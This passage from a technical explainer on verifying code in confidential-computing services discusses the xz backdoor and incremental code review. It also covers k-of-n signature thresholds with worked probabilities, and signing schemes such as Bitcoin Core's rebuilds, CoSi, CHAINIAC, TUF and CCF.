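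| Outside components | Digest of each component, and any review of that exact version |
| Not reviewed | Graphics firmware, model weights |

A client that knows nothing about the code could still refuse a release if any of the 14 commits had no review. The last row is as useful as the others because it shows which parts the customer still takes on trust.

The record also shows whether reviews of the changes add up to a review of the whole. If a reviewer has examined a version $S_0$ in full and somebody has examined each later change $d_i$, reviewers have covered all of the current version:

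$$S_n = S_0 + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n$$

A single unreviewed change breaks the chain, since it could contain anything. Reviewing changes separately can also miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. In 2023 another new contributor to xz, "Hans Jansen", supplied a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function at startup. Jia Tan merged it, then asked Google's automated testing service to switch the feature off in its tests because it wasn't compatible with them. The test files came the next year. Each change had a plausible purpose, but the back door took control through the new feature, which Google's tests no longer covered.

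A signature on a review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. Google's service accepted Jia Tan's request quickly because its software recognised Jia Tan as one of xz's maintainers. In 2021 Jia Tan had replaced a safe function in another project, libarchive, with a less safe one, and the project approved the change without noticing anything suspicious. It is still unclear whether that change was part of the attack. Attackers like such changes because they can pass them off as honest mistakes.

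Reviewers' names also mean little if one person can invent several. Nobody knows who was behind the accounts that supported Jia Tan, but accounts like these could have approved each other's changes. Lins and colleagues describe how Debian's package maintainers meet in person and check each other's identity documents before accepting a new signing key. They also consider electronic identity cards, but warn that attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and that having to give their real names would endanger some developers of privacy software.

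### Less code and shared reviews

An operator can also reduce the amount of code that needs review. Meta has removed all non-essential services from its base image, loads no extra kernel modules except the graphics drivers, and has cut unneeded dependencies from vLLM. It also disables OpenSSH logins in production. The xz back door worked only inside OpenSSH's server program, so it would not have worked on such a machine, even with the compromised library installed. A back door written for vLLM would still work, because vLLM is the inference engine and the service can't run without it.

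Most of what remains after such a reduction is software that thousands of other organisations also use, and they could share the cost of reviewing it. *Cargo Vet*, a tool for projects written in the Rust programming language, checks whether people the project trusts have reviewed its outside components. If a company with a similar service has already reviewed a library, the booking company can rely on that review and spend its own money reviewing a library nobody has read.

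*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a more demanding system, in which several parties review each component, check its origin and run it in a sandbox before certifying it. The paper argues that this would have prevented the xz attack. That is plausible, though the proposal hasn't faced a comparable attack. The xz back door checked for debugging tools and ran only under specific conditions, so it might have stayed inactive in a sandbox.

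Shared reviews would have failed against xz if they had been tied to the wrong files. A reviewer who read the repository and approved "xz 5.6.0" would not have seen the changed build file, and every distribution relying on her approval would still have built from the uploaded archive. Her record has to contain the digest of the files she read, and the build has to reject any others. She would also need to ask how any files she can't read were made. Lins and colleagues prefer that projects store the commands that generate their test data instead of the data itself, so that a reviewer can see where every byte comes from.

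## Endorsement by several signers

A customer who relies on one rebuilder or auditor can be misled if that party lies, makes a mistake or has its signing key stolen. The client can instead use a *threshold endorsement*, or *k-of-n rule*, and accept a reference value only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The booking client might hold the public keys of five organisations and send a passport number only if at least three of them have signed the measurement *m*.

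How much this helps depends on what the signers did before they signed. A signature on a digest could stand for any of these statements:

| Statement | What the signer did | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I saw this digest" | Received it, and perhaps kept a public copy | The release isn't secret |
| "I rebuilt it" | Built the published source and got the same measurement | Claims 2 and 3 |
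| "I reviewed its source" | Read the source and looked for certain faults | Claim 4, for that version and those faults |

Suppose the booking company puts the lines that steal passport numbers into its published source and announces *m′*. Three organisations truthfully sign "I saw *m′*", but none of them has opened the source. Thirty more signatures like these would make it harder for the company to deny having released *m′*, but the customer still wouldn't know what the image does. Three rebuilders would sign too, because *m′* does come from the published source. One reviewer who recognises the lines would help the customer more than all of these signers together.

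The signed text therefore has to include the statement. If the organisations sign only the 48 bytes of *m′*, the company can pass off three "I saw" signatures as reviews. A better record contains the statement, the measurement, the digest of the source commit and the date. The client can then require, for example, that three rebuilders and one reviewer all name the same commit.

deeglaze suggests another useful statement, a short-lived "heartbeat" about the vulnerabilities known in a version. An old image keeps its signatures from rebuilders and reviewers for ever, even after somebody finds a bug in it. If the client also requires a heartbeat from the past few days, the signers can withdraw their support by not issuing the next one.

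### Three of five

Suppose each of five signers has a 10 percent chance of being compromised and a 90 percent chance of being available when a release needs signing. These figures are only illustrations, and the calculation assumes that the signers are independent of one another. A bad release passes if at least *k* signers are compromised:

$$P(\text{bad release passes}) = \sum_{i=k}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{5-i}$$

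For *k* = 3 this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086. Swapping 0.1 and 0.9 in the formula gives the chance that enough signers are available for a good release.

| Signatures required | Bad release passes | Good release passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 0.410 | 0.99999 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.9995 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.991 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 0.919 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.590 |

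A single signer would approve a bad release with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.9, so requiring three of five signatures is better in both respects. Requiring all five stops almost every bad release but also delays about four good releases in ten, and some of those will be security fixes.

The risk depends heavily on the independence assumption. If there is also a 2 percent chance that one shared cause compromises all five signers, such as a back door in the compiler they all use, the risk with *k* = 3 rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to about 0.020, because no threshold protects against the shared cause. A company that already requires three of five signatures would do better to look for what its signers have in common than to require more signatures.

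The table also assumes that honest signers refuse to sign a bad release. Organisations that sign "I saw this digest" don't refuse, so a bad release would get three of their signatures about as reliably as a good one, with a probability of at least 0.991. Rebuilders refuse to sign an image that doesn't match the source, but they still sign one whose back door is in the source.

Reviewers would refuse if they noticed the back door. Suppose an honest reviewer finds a third of back doors, as in the earlier audit example, and all five reviewers respond. Each then approves a release with a back door with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, and at least three of the five approve it with probability 0.84. Counting approvals is therefore a poor rule for reviews. If one reviewer's finding is enough to stop the release, the back door gets through only when all five miss it or keep quiet, with probability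 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. But a single dishonest reviewer could then block every release, so somebody has to check whether a reported fault is real.

### Bitcoin Core's signed rebuilds

Bitcoin Core is a program for using the Bitcoin network, and a tampered copy could steal its user's money. According to Bitcoin Core's *Download* page, several contributors independently rebuild each release, then sign and publish the checksums of the resulting programs. The page advises users to choose a few signers they trust and check that enough of them signed the official checksums.

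Bitcoin Core's signature repository describes how contributors build in two stages. They first compile the programs from source. Windows and macOS also check for a publisher's signature inside the program, which only the holders of the publisher's keys can make. The key holders sign the compiled programs and give the signatures to the builders as separate files. In the second stage, each builder attaches these files and signs the digests of the finished programs. All builders therefore get the same bytes while the keys stay secret. The booking company could do the same if its image had to contain a publisher's signature.

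The project's release instructions also require at least six builders to get matching results before anybody uploads the programs. They had said three until glozow (2024) corrected them in *doc*.

Users can set a stricter rule. Bitcoin Core's *Verify Binaries* describes a script that checks the signatures, and one of its examples requires at least ten "trusted signatures". In March 2026, dplusplus1024 (2026) proposed a correction in *verifybinaries* because the script also counted signatures from keys the user hadn't marked as trusted. The contributor soon withdrew the proposal after concluding that the behaviour was probably intentional. A project member replied that this was at least the second case of confusion about the script in two months.

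Anybody can create ten keys in a few minutes, so a client that counts valid signatures from unknown keys may be counting one person ten times. The booking client should count only signers on its list, and count each signer only once.

A Bitcoin Core builder's signature means that the builder rebuilt the software. Some builders may also have read the code, but they don't say so when they sign.

### Thousands of witnesses and one short signature

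Witnesses for a log can also sign jointly. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) introduces a scheme for this called CoSi. An authority, such as a company that publishes software updates, sends every statement to a group of witnesses before releasing it. Clients reject the statement unless enough witnesses have signed.

Five separate signatures are easy to send and check, and Syta and colleagues consider this practical for tens or perhaps a few hundred signers. CoSi combines thousands of signatures into one. Each witness *i* has a secret number $x_i$ and a public key $X_i = G^{x_i}$. *G* is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody has a practical way to work out $x_i$ from $X_i$. To sign a statement *S*, they proceed as follows:

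1. Each witness picks a new random secret $v_i$ and sends the authority $V_i = G^{v_i}$.
2. The authority multiplies these values to get *V* and computes the challenge $c = h(V, S)$, which it sends to the witnesses.
3. Each witness returns $r_i = v_i - c\,x_i$.
4. The authority adds up the responses to get *r*. The joint signature is the pair (*c*, *r*).

The client multiplies the public keys of the witnesses who took part to get *X*. It can then recover *V*:

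$$G^{r}X^{c} = G^{\sum v_i - c\sum x_i}\; G^{c\sum x_i} = G^{\sum v_i} = V$$

If hashing this *V* together with *S* gives *c*, the signature is valid. The authority lists the missing witnesses in the signature, so the client can determine which witnesses signed and apply its own threshold.

A dishonest witness could choose a public key that lets him sign for Alice as well as himself. If Alice's key is $X_A$, he could publish $X_B = G^{b}X_A^{-1}$, where *b* is a number he knows. The product of the two keys is then $G^b$, so he could sign for both of them using only *b*. CoSi prevents this by requiring each witness to prove that they know the secret number behind their key, which he can't do for $X_B$.

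In tests with simulated network delays, Syta and colleagues collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. If nearly all the witnesses take part, the joint signature is shorter than 100 bytes. The client can check it without contacting anyone, which helps if an attacker controls the client's internet connection.

These signatures mean only that the witnesses have seen the statement and haven't "immediately found" it "erroneous". They still prevent a thief with the booking company's signing key from secretly sending one customer a false digest, unless he also controls enough witnesses.

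Witnesses can do more if they have time. Syta and colleagues mention rebuilding software from its source, which may take hours, and suggest collecting two joint signatures in parallel. Witnesses sign one to confirm that they have seen the statement and the other to confirm that they have validated it. A witness who hasn't finished checking gives only the first.

### Separate jobs in CHAINIAC

Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *CHAINIAC*, built on CoSi to design a complete system for software updates. It gives the work of reading, rebuilding and recording to different groups:

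1. The developers check the source of a new release, and at least a set number of them sign the release with their own keys.
2. Witness servers check these signatures against the project's published policy.
3. Some of the witnesses, called *build verifiers*, compile the source and compare the result with the developers' program.
4. If enough witnesses and build verifiers approve, they sign jointly, and the release goes into a public log. Clients accept only releases from this log.

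If the booking company used CHAINIAC, a thief with one developer's key couldn't release anything. If enough developers conspired to add a back door, the build verifiers would reproduce it, but the conspirators would have to publish the release in the log and couldn't send it secretly to one customer. Only the developers vouch for the source in this design, and Nikitin and colleagues leave the details of the developers' review to each project. If customers didn't trust the company's developers, it would also need outside reviewers.

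CHAINIAC requires more than a simple majority of witnesses, so that dishonest witnesses can't help create two versions of the log. If up to *f* witnesses may be dishonest, it needs at least 3*f* + 1 in total, and with exactly that many, 2*f* + 1 of them must sign. Any two groups large enough to sign then share at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

members. At least one member of both groups is honest and will refuse to sign a second, conflicting history. The booking client's rule of three out of five is weaker in this respect. Two groups of three may share only one signer, and if that signer is dishonest, the groups could approve two different images as version 4.2 without any honest signer noticing.

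The build verifiers can also work under a confidentiality agreement, so a company could let them compile secret source. The customer would then have to trust their results because it couldn't repeat the build. In tests on Debian packages with more than a hundred verifiers, each witness took five minutes on average to approve a release, mostly for rebuilding. Larger programs take much longer. Nikitin and colleagues mention that building the Tor Browser takes 32 hours on a modern laptop.

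### Who may change the list of signers

Anyone who can replace the signers can bypass the threshold, so the rule for changing the list of signers matters as much as the number of signatures required (*k*) and the number of signers (*n*).

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, has a separate *root* role whose keys determine which other keys may approve files and how many of them must sign. Each role can have its own threshold for the number of signatures required. Clients come with the first root keys built in, and under the specification the root keys should stay offline. If an attacker steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones in the normal way. If the attacker steals enough to reach the threshold, the publisher has to distribute new keys by some other route and should assume that the attacker has taken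 over customers' machines.

The signers who approve files under TUF tell clients which files to trust, but they needn't have rebuilt or reviewed those files. TUF also lets a project use a single key for everything, though the specification calls this insecure. A company that advertises TUF may therefore require several signatures or only one.

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) lets a consortium of organisations that share an application vote on which TEE measurements to permit. When a new version of the code is ready, a member proposes adding the new version's measurement to the permitted list, and the members vote with signed ballots. A script called the constitution determines whether the proposal has passed, for example by requiring a majority of members to approve it. The machines already in the network admit a new machine only if its attestation report contains a permitted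 measurement. The company that runs the machines can't introduce new code without the members' votes, unless the constitution allows it.

A CCF member who votes to permit the code doesn't have to give a reason. One may have rebuilt the new version and paid for an audit, while another may have approved it because everyone else did. A customer who isn't a member also needs somebody to vouch for the code that counts the votes.

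| Scheme | Who signs | What the signers assert | Who can change the signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin Core | Contributors who rebuild the release | "I rebuilt it" | Builders add keys by submitting them to the project; each user decides which to trust |
| CoSi | Witnesses that the authority selects | "I saw it", or "I validated it" if they had time | The authority, through software updates |
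| CHAINIAC | Developers, witnesses and build verifiers | Developers have checked the source; build verifiers have rebuilt it; witnesses have checked the approvals | Enough current developers or witnesses for their own group; root keys can replace the witnesses' keys |
| TUF | Holders of the keys for approving files | "Clients may trust this file" | Enough holders of root keys |
| CCF | Members of the consortium | "I agree to run this code" | The members, by another vote |

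### Two engineers at Meta

A company can also use a threshold internally. Hess and colleagues worried that a single Meta engineer could hide malicious code in WhatsApp's Private Processing. Meta could make this harder by requiring one engineer from each of two teams to approve a digest before Meta publishes it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team has 20 engineers and that one engineer in 1,000 would publish a malicious digest. If any of the 40 could publish alone, the chance that at least one would is about 4 percent. Under the two-team rule, publishing a malicious digest requires such a person on each team, and the chance of that is about 0.04 percent. The two would also have to find each other, and either might report the other.

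The rule protects much less against Meta itself. Both engineers work for the same company, and a senior manager could order both to approve an image or replace anyone who refused. This is a shared cause like the one in the calculation for five signers, and adding a third or tenth team wouldn't remove it. With more teams, more employees would know about the order and one might leak it, but WhatsApp's users can't count on that.

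WhatsApp also requires a signature from Cloudflare, which has no reason to obey Meta's managers, but this signature means only "I saw this digest".

A search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI service or agent that lets a multi-signature group or an on-chain vote set its accepted digests. Apple decides which releases its devices accept, and Tinfoil's client accepts what GitHub's build job signs after Tinfoil tags a release. Blockchain projects that run agents in TEEs are a likely source of the first clear case, because shared control of keys is already common among them.

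Finding signers who have something to vouch for is harder than adding the signing technology. Syta and colleagues needed to change only 315 lines to add joint signatures to an existing log server for website certificates. But outsiders can't sign "I rebuilt it" for a service they can't rebuild, and they couldn't rebuild about nine in ten of the deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined.

### Friendly signers and copied signatures

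The booking company could choose as signers five consultancies that depend on it for most of their income. The client would show five signatures, but the company could get a bad release approved by threatening to end the consultancies' contracts. CoSi and CHAINIAC have the same weakness, since the authority or the developers choose the witnesses.

Letting anyone join wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could then create enough fake signers to reach the threshold, as Syta and colleagues warn. Somebody has to choose the signers, but the operator needn't do it alone. Syta and colleagues also describe rules that divide signers into groups, each with its own threshold. The booking client could require signatures from two of three signers chosen by the company and two of three chosen by an association of travel agencies. Even if the company controlled all three of its own signers, it would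 still need two of the association's.

The company could still ship a new client with a list more favorable to itself. Customers who want protection from this need to get the client from someone else, or at least get the list from the association.

Signers may also copy one another. Suppose two rebuilders always sign whatever digest the first one publishes, to save themselves the work of rebuilding. A thief who compromises the first rebuilder then gets three signatures at once. With the earlier figures, the chance of a bad release passing rises from 0.0086 to 0.1, the same as with a single signer.

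The rebuilders can prevent this by committing to their results before anyone reveals them. The company first gives them the source but holds back *m*. Rebuilder *i* builds the image, gets $m_i$, picks a random number $z_i$ and publishes

$$h(m_i,\ z_i,\ \text{the rebuilder's name})$$

After all the rebuilders have committed to their values, they publish $m_i$ and $z_i$, and anybody can check the hashes. A rebuilder who skipped the build would have had nothing to copy. Two rebuilders could still share a result in private, and the company could leak $m$ to a rebuilder it favours. It would help catch them if the company occasionally gave each rebuilder a different wrong value in secret, because a rebuilder who commits to that value has clearly not done the build.

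Reviewers are harder to test this way, because two honest reviewers may both report "no back door found" for the same source. They could instead commit to their detailed notes, which will differ between two people who really read the code.

### Urgent patches and lost keys

Requiring several signatures delays every release, including fixes for bugs that attackers are already exploiting. deeglaze gives the example of BlackLotus, a vulnerability found in 2023 in the firmware that starts a computer. Because the cloud providers controlled the firmware, they could force virtual machines to restart with a fixed version faster than most customers would have managed. Waiting for outside signers would have delayed the fix.

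The delay depends on how many signatures the client requires. Suppose five rebuilders need 2, 3, 5, 24 and 70 hours to confirm an urgent patch. A client that requires three signatures can accept it after 5 hours, while one that requires all five has to wait 70. An emergency rule like the one for audits could also work. For 48 hours, the client could accept a patch with three "I saw this digest" signatures. After that, it would reject the patch unless three rebuilders had confirmed it.

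Syta and colleagues suggest a different solution for device makers. A device would require signatures from, say, half the witnesses before installing an update automatically, but would accept few or none if the owner unlocked the device and started the update herself. The maker could then still repair its devices if many witnesses disappeared or tried to extort money by refusing to sign. This works less well for the booking agent, because the company could ask customers to click "Continue" to finish their booking, and most would probably do so.

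If one of the five signers loses its key and nobody replaces it, the chance of getting three signatures for a good release falls from 0.991 to 0.948. It falls to 0.729 after a second loss, and after a third the client can never accept another release.

Bitcoin Core's users have faced a mild form of this problem. In *Stop the GPG verification madness* (2022), someone complained that a signer's key might expire or disappear from the public key server at any time. One reply pointed out that the remaining signatures should still verify, so users need only the keys of the signers they trust.

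That is a good answer while enough signers remain. Over several years the booking client also needs a way to replace keys. CHAINIAC has a suitable rule, which requires enough holders of the current keys to sign the new list. Replacing a lost key promptly keeps the group large enough to do this. The company should also agree with its customers on a recovery procedure in case too many keys are lost at once. The holders of the recovery keys could then replace the whole group of signers, so customers should have as much say in choosing these holders as in choosing the original five signers.
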